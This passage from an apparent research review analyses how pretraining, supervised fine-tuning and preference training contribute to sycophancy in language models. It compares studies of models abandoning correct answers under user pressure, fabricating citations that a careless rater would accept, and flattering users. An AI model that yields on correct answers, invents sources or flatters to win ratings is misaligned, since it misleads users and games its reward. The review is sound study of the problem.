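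In the real data, later training multiplied the lead of the model's top answer over its second choice by between two and twenty, depending on the lineage and dataset. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed. The trained models changed their answers less often than their base models did, although the suggestions pushed them at least as hard.

Yao and colleagues sorted the questions each model had answered correctly by itself into fifths by the size of the gap, so that models could be compared at equal firmness. The questions may still differ between models, since each has its own set of correct answers.

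### What base models already do, and what they mostly do not

All four base models deferred to claims in the prompt, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons of this kind and checked each across five lineages and four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same claim was stronger in the finished model as in its base model. Later training mostly changed the size of the differences, by amounts that varied between recipes.

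Some of this deference has little to do with the speaker. On MMLU, the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. Mentioning the letter in the prompt was enough to make the model more likely to choose it. A study that treats the whole shift as sycophancy will overstate how much both base and trained models defer to people.

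The result was different in conversation, when the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be tested usually kept their answers. When the questions were divided into fifths by how firmly the model held its answer, each base model gave up at most 20 percent of its answers in any fifth, except Qwen's in its two least firm fifths. The base models gave up almost none in the firmest fifth. The released models gave up more than half of their least firmly held answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their firmest. Base models did less well on another dataset, whose questions had only two options.

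When the user named an alternative answer in conversation, the trained models adopted it on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had got right, compared with 12 to 52 percent when the same sentence came before the question. For several of these models, how strongly they had favored the original answer made little difference. Llama's base model also switched about half of the time, so even this test doesn't cleanly separate base models from assistants.

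The behaviour was already present after SFT, before preference training. In the Tulu 3 lineage, the SFT checkpoint gave way most, and DPO reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, the behaviour grew through SFT, DPO and the final stage. A study that compared only the base and finished Tulu 3 models could attribute the behaviour to preference training, which had actually weakened it.

Yao and colleagues' distinction explains some of the earlier disagreement, because Perez and colleagues tested claims in a prompt while several later studies tested objections in conversation. It doesn't explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's base models differed on the same kind of single-turn test. The base models themselves may account for that difference. Huang and Cai followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and found that the tendency to yield appears at different stages of training in different lineages. K2-Horizon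 3.7B yielded from its earliest public checkpoint, while Apertus 8B yielded very little until SFT. Across 29 lineages, the typical change from base to finished model was 0.11 on their scale, with increases in some lineages and decreases in others.

Huang and Cai found that models in most lineages abandon earlier answers even before post-training. This is compatible with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models held steady when the user only objected, because in Huang and Cai's main test the user stated an opposing opinion. In Olmo 3 7B, the question "Are you sure?" had almost no more effect than a neutral remark. Huang and Cai also wrote the assistant's first answer themselves, so the model was abandoning an answer it might never have chosen.

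The neutral remark was an important control. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B dropped 46 percent of the planted verdicts when the user said something neutral. A study without that control would have counted all of those as giving in to pressure. The lack of such a control could explain some of the high rates of giving in that other researchers have reported for small base models.

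### Fabricated citations

Naboulsi's study tested a different way to win approval without giving better answers, which is to make up references that look as good as real ones to a rater who doesn't check them. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine, and Naboulsi finalized them before querying any model. One third of them asked for well-known sources, one third for real but obscure ones, and one third for sources that don't exist.

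The main analysis used three lineages, Tulu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and OLMo 2 at 13 billion, each at four stages: base, SFT, DPO and final. Every model answered each question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers. A model with web search checked the citations that automatic database searches could not confirm, and later rechecked many that the searches had confirmed. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one false citation.

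On the obscure questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8 percent for base models to 56.7 percent for final ones. Most of the increase came with SFT, after which the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high as for the base models. The odds were about 17 times the base level after DPO and remained there after the final stage. The base models' rate is low partly because they rarely cite anything, which leaves few citations that could be false.

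The clearest evidence comes from changing the prompt but not the weights. When Naboulsi added a request for at least two academic citations, fabrication rose from 34.2 to 73.7 percent in the trained models but fell from 9.0 to 0.8 percent in the three base models. The base models' rate fell because they mostly stopped citing, not because they became more careful.

A fourth base model, added later with two other checkpoints, did the opposite. These are the raw rates for each one:

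| Base model | Question alone | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Naboulsi doesn't know why Qwen's base model responded to the request as a trained assistant would. With that model included, the average for base models barely moved, and the rise in trained models was almost unchanged, at 39.8 points.

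A request for citations may produce longer answers with more room for mistakes. To test this, Naboulsi wrote another prompt that asked for at least three detailed paragraphs and didn't mention sources. Trained models fabricated in 34.3 percent of answers to the question alone, 45.5 percent of answers to the prompt for detailed paragraphs, and 73.8 percent of answers to the prompt for citations. Length therefore accounts for some of the rise, but the request for citations added 28.4 points. The original checking procedure, which had accepted many false citations, gave a smaller difference of 12.6 points.

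The length control doesn't rule out the possibility that the models invented sources because they were following instructions. Post-training teaches models to do what a user asks. A model that follows the instruction to cite two sources, but can't look any up, will invent them even if training never rewarded invention. The base models' low rates of invented sources fit this explanation, because those models didn't follow the instruction. Naboulsi says that separating the effect of instruction-following from the effect of the reward would require changing the reward during training, which this study didn't do.

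In another experiment, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed, to test whether a careless judge would encourage the behaviour. The model preferred the final OLMo 2 model's answer to the base model's in 86 percent of pairs. When both answers contained the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52 percent, close to chance, so the preference came almost entirely from the number of citations. This makes a link between the behaviour and reward plausible, but the preference model was a stand-in and was not used to train the assistants.

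The exact percentages are uncertain. In a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the checking procedure caught 78 percent of the false ones, and 78 percent of the citations it flagged were false. No one else checked the labels.

### Whether a base model is free of assistant data

The case for using a base model assumes that it has never learned from an assistant or from people's preferences. Mid-training makes this doubtful, because Olmo 3's base model trained on instructions with responses at that stage, and other developers add conversations with AI systems.

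*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a training recipe for NVIDIA's Nemotron models. In one run, ten percent of the 500 billion tokens came from agent traces, which are records of AI systems using tools to complete tasks. The team formatted the traces with the Nemotron chat template and trained only on the assistant's turns. Earlier "teacher" models generated some of the traces. If those teachers had been through preference training, the new base model learned to imitate the resulting behavior without seeing any preference data.

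Assistant data added before SFT can change what a model does after it. In an early experiment, the team gave three copies of a smaller Nemotron model the same SFT. The copy with no mid-training solved 59.7 percent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The copy mid-trained without agent traces solved 60.5 percent, and the copy mid-trained with them solved 63.5 percent. These scores measure coding ability, so they don't show that mid-training passes on a tendency to flatter or make persuasive errors.

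Huang and Cai's checkpoints provide evidence closer to exploitation. When Olmo 3 7B began mid-training on data that included instructions, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps. The model's tendency to follow an opinion in a single prompt hardly changed. Apertus 8B also had instruction-style sources in its pretraining data, but its score stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 until SFT. Instruction data may have caused the jump in Olmo 3, but other parts of the data changed at the same time, and instruction data doesn't always have that effect.

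Web text is a second possible route. People have posted large numbers of chatbot answers online since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and any later web crawl may include them. A base model trained on such a crawl could pick up an assistant's tone, or its habit of agreeing, without any deliberate mid-training. It is not known how much this changes a base model's answers to raters, and Qwen's unexplained citations are not enough evidence to tell.

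Assistant text on the web can't explain every case of sycophancy in base models, because some cases are older than that text. Perez and colleagues' models and Google's PaLM date from 2022, before chatbot answers were common online. Huang and Cai also cite work on OLMo 2 in which a suggested answer began to sway the model within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. People in ordinary writing often agree with each other and defer to experts, so a model could learn to do the same from human text alone.

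Before relying on a base model, researchers can check the developer's documentation, which may say whether the released checkpoint comes before or after mid-training and when the web data was collected. Where earlier checkpoints are public, as they are for Olmo 3, a study can use one from before instruction data was added to the training data. That checkpoint will probably answer less reliably, leaving more unusable answers to account for.

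## The supervised fine-tuned checkpoint as the control

Researchers who want to isolate preference training often use the SFT checkpoint as the "before" model, because a comparison with the base model would also include the effects of SFT. The difference between the preference-trained model and the SFT checkpoint (R−S) is the effect of preference training if three conditions hold: preference training started from the SFT checkpoint's weights, both models answer in the same format, and nothing but preference training separates them. Each condition fails for some released models. Even when all three hold, the SFT checkpoint may have learned from answers that a preference-trained model wrote.

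### Whether the SFT checkpoint is the parent

A similar checkpoint can't replace the real parent, even if it comes from the same base model. Huang and Cai measured how far a user's pressure moved each model on each of 240 short moral stories. They tried to predict a released model's pattern across the stories from another checkpoint, after allowing for how that checkpoint behaved without pressure. For Tulu 3 8B, using its own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85 percent of the prediction error that remained after this adjustment, while using a sibling trained from the same base model by another route removed only 19 percent.

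Hermes 3 and Meta's instruct model are both built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model. In one story they were given, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed with the planted verdict, the probability of dropping it rose from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes 3 and from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's model. A researcher who used one assistant's SFT checkpoint as the control for the other would count such differences as effects of preference training.

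Finding the parent can take some care. The Olmo 3 Instruct models went through SFT twice, because the team started Instruct's SFT from the SFT checkpoint of Think, the reasoning version. This doesn't affect R−S, but S−B covers both rounds of SFT. InstructGPT's SFT model was not PPO's starting point.

SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model from Hugging Face, is a harder case. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, list the checkpoint that represents its preference stage as a "soup", an average of several checkpoints' weights. The final model merges that soup with a long-context checkpoint from before SFT. On a test of giving way to the user, the soup scored 48.0 percent and the long-context checkpoint 50.6 percent, but the merged model scored 42.6 percent, lower than either. Subtracting an earlier checkpoint's score from the final model's would count this drop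 from merging as an effect of training.

### Whether the formats match

The format premise holds much better for SFT checkpoints than for base models. Yang and colleagues used a GPT model to discard incoherent or unresponsive answers to personal questions. It kept 15 to 48 percent of the base models' answers and 93 to 99 percent of the SFT checkpoints' answers, except on one of three question sets, where it kept 75 percent of the answers from SmolLM3's SFT checkpoint.

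Two models can share a format and differ in how firmly they hold their answers, so even with the SFT checkpoint as the control, the models need to be compared at equal firmness. Yao and colleagues found that the lead of OLMo 2's top answer over its second choice grew at every stage of training. In Tulu 3 the lead grew through SFT and DPO, then stopped. The larger lead after DPO doesn't fully explain why DPO made Tulu 3 less likely to give way to a bare objection, because the SFT checkpoint gave way more often than the DPO checkpoint at every level of firmness.

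### Whether only preference training lies between

Released assistants usually don't meet this premise because of RLVR, which can matter as much for sycophancy as it did for Olmo 3's mathematics scores. On a test of agreement with the user's opinions, Yang and colleagues measured 79.6 percent for the Olmo 3 7B SFT checkpoint, 81.8 percent after DPO and 93.5 percent for the final model. RLVR therefore added 11.7 points of the 13.9-point increase. The cause is unknown, and automatic checks of answers don't obviously reward agreement with a user's politics.

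Using the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint saved directly before preference training as the control rules out earlier training as the cause of a change. It doesn't show which part of preference training caused the change, because that stage adds new prompts and more training steps as well as preference data.

### Nine comparisons with a small effect

Yang and colleagues applied three sycophancy tests to every available stage of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B.

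The first, SycEval, used 500 school mathematics questions and 500 medical questions. When a model answered correctly, GPT-5.5 wrote arguments for a wrong answer. The arguments came at four increasing strengths: simple disagreement, a claim of expertise, a false justification and an invented academic citation. The researchers presented each argument both as a reply to the model's answer and as a note before the question in a new conversation. GPT-5.4 mini judged the answers. The score is the share of these challenges that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

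The second test used Perez and colleagues' opinion questions from 2022. The score is the share of answers that side with the user, so 50 percent is neutral. The third test, ELEPHANT, covers advice and personal conflicts. GPT-4o judged whether each answer emotionally validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's framing. The ELEPHANT scores below are averages of four such measures. On all three tests, a higher score means more sycophancy. SmolLM3's preference stage used APO (anchored preference optimization), a relative of DPO, and the other two models used DPO.

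| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference-trained | Final | R−S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 | −5.4 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | +3.3 |
| | Tulu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 | −5.8 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | +2.2 |
| | Tulu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 | +7.2 |
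| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 | −2.4 |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | +4.0 |
| | Tulu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 | −0.8 |

The SFT checkpoint scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained model in all nine cases. Preference training raised the score in four of them, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change over all nine was about +0.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, and that pretraining and SFT had largely established it already.

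The 92 percent figure overstates how much SFT had done, because Tulu 3's base model already had 78 percent of the preference-trained model's score on the opinion test. A better measure is the share of the rise from the base model to the preference-trained model that came from SFT. On the opinion test, this is 64 percent for Tulu 3 and 78 percent for Olmo 3, which leaves a meaningful share for preference training.

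The averages also combine changes in opposite directions. One part of ELEPHANT uses Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. After DPO, Olmo 3 offered these writers emotional validation 13.6 points more often and avoided direct guidance 18.1 points more often, but it accepted their framing 17.2 points less often. The average in the table includes only emotional validation. When the researchers asked for only a verdict on the same posts, SmolLM3 sided with the writer 81.7 percent of the time after SFT and 54.2 percent after preference training. Some of that drop came from replies with no readable verdict, which counted as not sycophantic and rose from 10.9 to 17.4 percent.

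After preference training, a model can also yield as often as before but on different questions. Huang and Cai found that the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct predicted 53 percent of the final model's pattern of yielding, by the measure described earlier, and the DPO checkpoint predicted 92 percent. Preference training had changed which stories the model yielded on. An R−S near zero therefore means that the average stayed about the same, but the preference stage may still have altered many individual answers.

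### How the effect of SFT changes sign

The claim that sycophancy is present by the end of SFT also depends on what training came before SFT. SmolLM3 went through mid-training on reasoning text between the base model and SFT, and Yang and colleagues tested the mid-trained checkpoint too.

| SmolLM3 checkpoint | SycEval, all | SycEval, mathematics | SycEval, medicine | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
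| Base | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 71.4 |
| Mid-training | 24.5 | 8.2 | 69.6 | 96.1 |
| SFT | 53.4 | 37.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| SFT − base | −12.5 | −28.6 | +19.9 | +20.4 |
| SFT − mid-training | +28.9 | +28.8 | +16.4 | −4.3 |

SmolLM3's SFT checkpoint abandons right answers less often than the base model but more than twice as often as the mid-training checkpoint. On the opinion test, both differences are reversed. Only the comparison with the mid-training checkpoint estimates the effect of the SFT stage, because the comparison with the base model also includes the effect of mid-training. Even that estimate is uncertain, since the mid-training checkpoint writes out its reasoning without marking where it ends, which may have affected how the judge scored it.

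SycEval's pooled rate counts only questions that the model first answered correctly, so the mix of subjects differs between checkpoints. Judging from the published rates, mathematics supplied about 73 percent of the mid-training checkpoint's challenges and 67 percent of the SFT checkpoint's. If mathematics and medicine were weighted equally, the rate would fall by about 4 points from base to SFT instead of 12.5, and rise by about 23 points from mid-training to SFT instead of 28.9. In all three model families, SFT lowered the rate on mathematics and raised it on medicine, relative to the base model.

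R−S for SmolLM3 is still −5.4 whichever earlier checkpoint a researcher treats as the base model. This is an advantage of the SFT control, since a dispute over what counts as a base model affects the estimate for SFT but not the one for preference training.

### An Olmo 3 study with a large effect

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied one of the same lineages in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* and came to a different conclusion. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and then replied with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." None of the challenges suggested another answer. The Olmo 3 7B SFT checkpoint switched to a wrong answer 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 31.6 percent for the DPO checkpoint and 33.0 percent for the final model. Preference training more than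 doubled the rate, and RLVR barely changed it.

The researchers then ran DPO themselves from the same SFT checkpoint, changing only the preference data. About half of Olmo 3's 260,000 pairs come from "delta learning", which pairs a preferred answer from a large model (Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion parameters) with a rejected answer from a small one (Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion). GPT-4.1 judged most of the remaining pairs, which came from a pool of 23 open models. The table also gives results for six other challenges that did name a wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?"

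| DPO data, starting from the SFT checkpoint | Switched, no alternative named | Switched, wrong option named |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Full Olmo 3 preference data | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% | 97.0% |
| Delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| 10,000 delta-learning pairs | 14.3% | 97.7% |
| 75,000 delta-learning pairs | 31.1% | 98.1% |
| Delta-learning pairs, labels swapped | 0.6% | 81.7% |

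When no alternative was named, R−S ranged from −11.9 to +25.6 points depending on the data. The runs share a parent and a training method, so this is strong evidence that the preference data caused the difference. The swapped run needs some caution because it rewarded the weak model's answers, and the resulting model's MMLU accuracy fell from 56.3 to 39.3 percent under a strict length limit. Part of that drop came from the model often reaching the limit before giving a letter.

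How much a model learned to yield depended on both teachers. Qwen3-32B itself switched in response to 13.6 percent of challenges and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6 percent, a ratio of about 22.5. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' rates.

DPO's objective suggests why the ratio matters. When one model C writes every preferred answer and one model W writes every rejected answer, the reward that best fits the data is

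reward for answer y = ln(probability of y under C / probability of y under W)

An answer gets a high reward if C gives it much more often than W does, even if C rarely gives it. If yielding to a challenge were a single answer, its reward would be ln(22.5), or about 3.1, while the reward for standing firm would be ln(0.864 / 0.994), or about −0.14. Yielding would get the higher reward even though Qwen3-32B stands firm six times out of seven. This could explain how the trained model came to yield almost three times as often as the stronger teacher, but not how the tendency passes through training data that contains almost no challenges.

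Six related methods that also learn from preferred and rejected answers produced rates between 32.4 and 44.5 percent from the same SFT checkpoint, so the effect isn't limited to DPO. The highest figure is unreliable because that model gave no readable letter in nearly half of its second replies.

Tulu 3's rate instead fell, from 11.4 percent after SFT to 7.0 percent after DPO on its own preference data, which came entirely from GPT judgments. When Blank and colleagues trained the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint on Olmo 3's preference data, the rate rose to 28.6 percent. An effect attributed to preference training in one lineage may therefore be due to its preference data.

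### What reconciles the two studies

The two studies used different tests of whether a model keeps a correct answer.

| | Yang and colleagues (SycEval) | Blank and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Mathematics and medicine, answered in free text | Multiple-choice, answered with a letter |
| Questions counted | Those that each model first got right | Those that all 49 tested checkpoints got right |
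| Challenge | Always names a wrong answer | Main result uses challenges that name no answer |
| Position | Half after the model's answer, half before the question | After the model's answer |
| Scoring | GPT-5.4 mini compares the answer with a reference | A program reads the letter |
| Olmo 3, SFT to DPO | 60.5% to 63.8% | 12.5% to 31.6% |

The most important difference is whether the user names a wrong answer. When users in Blank and colleagues' study named one, Olmo 3 switched 97.5 percent of the time after SFT and 96.7 percent after DPO. The rate after SFT was already so close to 100 percent that DPO had little room to raise it. Yao and colleagues found that every OLMo 2 checkpoint after the base model also adopted the named alternative on all of its most firmly held answers.

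The retrained Tulu 3 model supports this explanation, and a ceiling can't be responsible for its results. Training on Olmo 3's preference data raised its rate of switching from 11.4 to 28.6 percent when the user named no alternative, but lowered it from 71.4 to 60.8 percent when the user named one. For the same two checkpoints, the sign of R−S depends on the wording of the user's reply.

Both studies also found that DPO made Olmo 3 switch more often and Tulu 3 less often. They disagree about the size of the effect and about whether to call preference training the main cause. Yang and colleagues' nine comparisons include no bare objection, so they aren't evidence against Blank and colleagues' result. Blank and colleagues tested neither opinions nor personal advice, so their result doesn't show that preference training causes those kinds of sycophancy. Their SFT checkpoint also gave way almost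 every time a user named a wrong option, which makes it hard to say that the behaviour as a whole began with DPO.

Some of the gap remains unexplained. Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint was already at 86.7 percent on SycEval's medical questions, but it had plenty of room to rise from 46.9 percent on mathematics. DPO added only 6.6 points there, even though every challenge named a wrong answer. A model that must work through a calculation may find its error or confirm its first answer, which a model limited to one letter can't do. Half of SycEval's challenges also came before the question, when the model had no earlier answer to defend, and the published rates combine these with those made after the model answered. Blank and colleagues used the 1,032 questions that every checkpoint answered correctly, only 7.3 percent of the MMLU test set, so their questions were easier than usual.

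Neither study included a neutral second turn, although Huang and Cai's work showed that some models abandon a planted verdict after a remark that applies no pressure. DPO might make a model more likely to change its answer whenever the conversation continues. Testing bare objections, named alternatives and neutral remarks on the same questions, with both letter and free-text answers, would settle much of this uncertainty.

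### Why reading the preference data is not enough

Blank and colleagues' work suggests that a researcher without the SFT checkpoint cannot always judge preference training by inspecting its data. Only 4 percent of Olmo 3's preference examples were multi-turn conversations. A search for users correcting the assistant on facts found 11 examples, and in those both the preferred and the rejected answer did what the user asked.

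The researchers also checked whether the data rewarded agreement more generally. They had Claude Sonnet 5 score how far each answer in every pair endorsed the user's view, without knowing which answer was preferred. The preferred answers showed agreement in 5.93 percent of cases and the rejected ones in 6.41 percent. Where only one of the two answers endorsed a false belief, that answer was preferred just 10.6 percent of the time, so the data appeared to train the model to correct people.

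Blank and colleagues also used the model's internal activations to rank the pairs by how closely they matched the change that DPO had caused, but removing as many as 60,000 of the closest matches barely affected the behaviour. Models trained on the 25,000 pairs expected to encourage yielding most were less than 3 points more sycophantic than models trained on random sets of the same size. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that changing only the data or the loss failed to solve the same problem in models of up to 32 billion parameters. They reduced the behaviour without altering the data by penalizing the model when its preference between two answers depended on an internal representation of sycophancy.

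These results weaken a second argument by Yang and colleagues. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly the training data activated it. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were also SFT datasets. They took this as a sign that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

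A model doesn't necessarily become sycophantic in proportion to the sycophantic text it trains on. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the same pairs of answers moved the rate of yielding from 38.1 to 0.6 percent. Yang and colleagues' measure would hardly detect that swap, because preferred answers in Olmo 3's data scored only 0.020 higher than rejected ones, compared with an average score of 0.052 for the SFT data. The measure may also pick up things other than sycophancy. Two of the top-scoring datasets consist of mathematics problems about invented people, such as a farmer who weighs his cows, and Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named individuals and cheerful words. They don't claim that the scores establish a cause.

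### SFT answers written by preference-trained models

The three premises concern what happens after SFT. R−S also relies on the SFT checkpoint not having already learned the effects of preference training, which is doubtful with current data. Contractors wrote the SFT answers for InstructGPT, but developers now often generate them with an existing assistant, which has usually been through preference training itself.

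Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models, which had undergone preference training, generated a sizable share of the SFT data in the three recipes they studied. Because the developers of those models don't publish detailed recipes, the researchers "cannot identify this possible upstream influence". It is therefore unclear whether the sycophancy that appears during SFT came from the frontier models' preference training.

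Qwen3-32B appears to have influenced SmolLM3 through supervised fine-tuning and Olmo 3 through preference training. At least five of SmolLM3's SFT datasets have Qwen3-32B in their names. It also wrote the preferred answers in Olmo 3's delta-learning data, through which it appears to have passed on a tendency to yield. A researcher would therefore count its influence in the change from the base model to the SFT checkpoint (S−B) for SmolLM3, but in the change after the SFT checkpoint (R−S) for Olmo 3.

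Imitation alone can produce some of the increase in yielding. When Blank and colleagues gave the Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint another round of SFT on only the preferred answers, its rate of yielding rose from 12.5 to 21.3 percent, an increase less than half as large as DPO's.

In a hypothetical example, a model with SFT on human-written answers yields to 10 percent of challenges, and preference training raises this to 35 percent, so R−S is 25 points. If a preference-trained assistant wrote the SFT answers instead, the SFT checkpoint might already yield to 25 percent. If preference training still raised the rate to 35 percent, R−S would be only 10 points. That figure is correct for this developer's preference stage, but it understates the total contribution of preference training. The bias can also run the other way. If the assistant's makers had trained it to keep its answers when challenged, the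 SFT checkpoint might yield to only 5 percent, and R−S would be 30 points.

In a first attempt to look at human preferences directly, Yang and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs of human-written Reddit replies for activation of their sycophancy direction. Readers had preferred one reply in each pair. The replies scored below the SFT and preference data of all three model families. The preferred replies scored only 0.006 to 0.010 higher than the rejected ones, compared with 0.020 to 0.025 in the models' preference data. This hints that these readers' choices favored sycophancy less than the choices in the models' preference data. It isn't strong evidence, because the researchers trained no model on the replies, and Reddit readers may not judge answers the way paid raters do.

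An experiment could remove the doubt by varying who writes the SFT answers. Researchers would start with one base model whose training data contains little or no assistant text. They would fine-tune one copy on answers written by people and another on a preference-trained assistant's answers to the same prompts, then give both copies identical preference training. The difference between the two SFT checkpoints would estimate what the assistant had passed on, and comparing the two values of R−S would show how much this changes the measured effect.

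Answers by people and by assistants differ in more than preference training, however, since assistants tend to write longer and more uniform text. A better-controlled version would use answers from two models in one open lineage, such as Olmo 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints. Both would answer the same prompts, and each set of answers would train a separate copy of the base model. Any consistent difference between the copies would then come from the DPO training of the model that wrote the answers. Blank and colleagues ran a similar experiment on preference data with 15 pairs of teachers, so the method is already practical for models of this size.

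## A general-purpose chat model as the starting point

Many developers publish a base model and an assistant but no SFT checkpoint between them. Researchers using these models often take the assistant as their "before" model, train it further on new preference data and compare the result with the original. The assistant already answers in a consistent format, and it is usually better than anything a small team could fine-tune itself. But its developer has already trained it on preferences, so the comparison measures only the effect of additional preference training, whether of the same kind or a different one.

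A starting model labelled "SFT" in a paper may already have had preference training. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a variant of DPO, used two kinds of starting model. The researchers made some by fine-tuning base models on public data. The others were assistants released by Meta and Mistral, which the researchers considered more powerful but "more opaque". They couldn't tell whether the companies had stopped at SFT or gone on to RLHF, and called the assistants "SFT models" for simplicity. But according to *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025), Meta gave its Llama 3 models several rounds of DPO. The scores marked "SFT" for Llama 3 Instruct in *SimPO* therefore belong to a preference-trained model.

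### Marginal and total effects

Let C be the chat model, R the same model after the new training, and S the SFT checkpoint that C came from, which is often unpublished. Then

m(R) − m(S) = [m(C) − m(S)] + [m(R) − m(C)]

The left-hand side is the total effect of preference training, provided the developer trained nothing else between S and C. The last bracket is the marginal effect, which is all a study starting from the chat model can measure. A company deciding whether to retrain its assistant on a new source of feedback needs the marginal effect, but someone asking whether preference training teaches models to exploit raters needs the total effect.

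The marginal effect's share of the total varies. Suppose a model's answers to a question are either agreeable or candid, and the reward model scores agreeable ones higher by Δ. One full round of training adds Δ/β to the log-odds of an agreeable answer, according to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the developer repeats the training with the new model as the reference policy, the log-odds rise by Δ/β again. The table shows three rounds with Δ/β = 2, starting from an SFT checkpoint that gives an agreeable answer 10 percent of the time.

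| Model | Agreeable answers | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 10% | |
| After one round | 45% | +35 points |
| After two rounds | 86% | +41 points |
| After three rounds | 98% | +12 points |

Although the reward and the training are the same in every round, a researcher who adds one round would report a change of 35 points when starting from the SFT checkpoint, 41 from an assistant that has had one round, and 12 from an assistant that has had two. The change in log-odds would be 2 each time, but log-odds become unreliable when a rate is close to 0 or 100 percent.

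In this example, training always makes the model more agreeable, but the starting model can also determine the direction of the change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers. If 30 percent of a model's answers flatter the user but 50 percent of its highest-scoring answers do, training will increase flattery. If an assistant's earlier training left it with only clumsy flattery, which the reward model scores poorly, training on the same reward would make it flatter users less.

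As a correction, the same work proposes finding the policy closest to the usual RLHF result that is no more sycophantic than the starting model. If the starting model is an assistant that already flatters users, this correction only keeps the sycophancy from increasing.

### A modest gain over an assistant

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, measured a marginal effect with real users. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier, and used those ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One version learned from everyone's ratings through ordinary DPO, and the other also learned a short code for each person. Participants then talked to four models without knowing which was which: the two tuned models, the original assistant, and an untuned model with information about the participant in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues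 call the original assistant "Base", though Meta had already trained it on preferences.

When participants chose the best of four opening answers, the odds of choosing the model tuned on everyone's ratings were 1.31 times those of choosing the original. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the tuned model would win 57 percent of direct comparisons with the original. The personalized model's odds ratio of 1.46 corresponds to 59 percent. InstructGPT beat its SFT model 73.4 percent of the time.

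The win rate may be smaller because Meta's training had already produced most of the available gain. The two studies also differ in their models, data and raters, so comparing them can't establish this. Running the same DPO from an SFT checkpoint would be a better test, but Meta has not released one for this model.

Further training still strengthened habits that people reward. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations on scales from 1 to 10, and the tuned models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting as a friend and not a tool) and 0.46 higher on how specific their answers were. These increases add to whatever Meta's training had left in the assistant, so 0.50 is probably smaller than the full effect of preference training on sycophancy.

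The comparison group also matters because the grading compares the two tuned models with both untuned ones, including the one with personal information in its prompt. Opening answers averaged 355 characters for the tuned models, 306 for the original assistant and 262 for the prompted model. The reported increase of 71 characters is relative to the average of the two untuned models, and the increase over the original assistant alone is 49.

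Kirk and colleagues asked people to talk about their values, controversial subjects and their emotional wellbeing, so there was no gold label to separate better answers from merely pleasing ones. In their regression, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a conversation rating 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale, and each extra point of specificity with a rating 4.88 points higher, at equal length. Multiplying these figures by the changes in the grades gives a rough estimate that sycophancy accounts for about 1.1 points and specificity for about 2.2 of the roughly 7-point gap between tuned and untuned models. These are correlations, so they don't establish why people preferred the tuned models.

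### A large gain toward a narrow target

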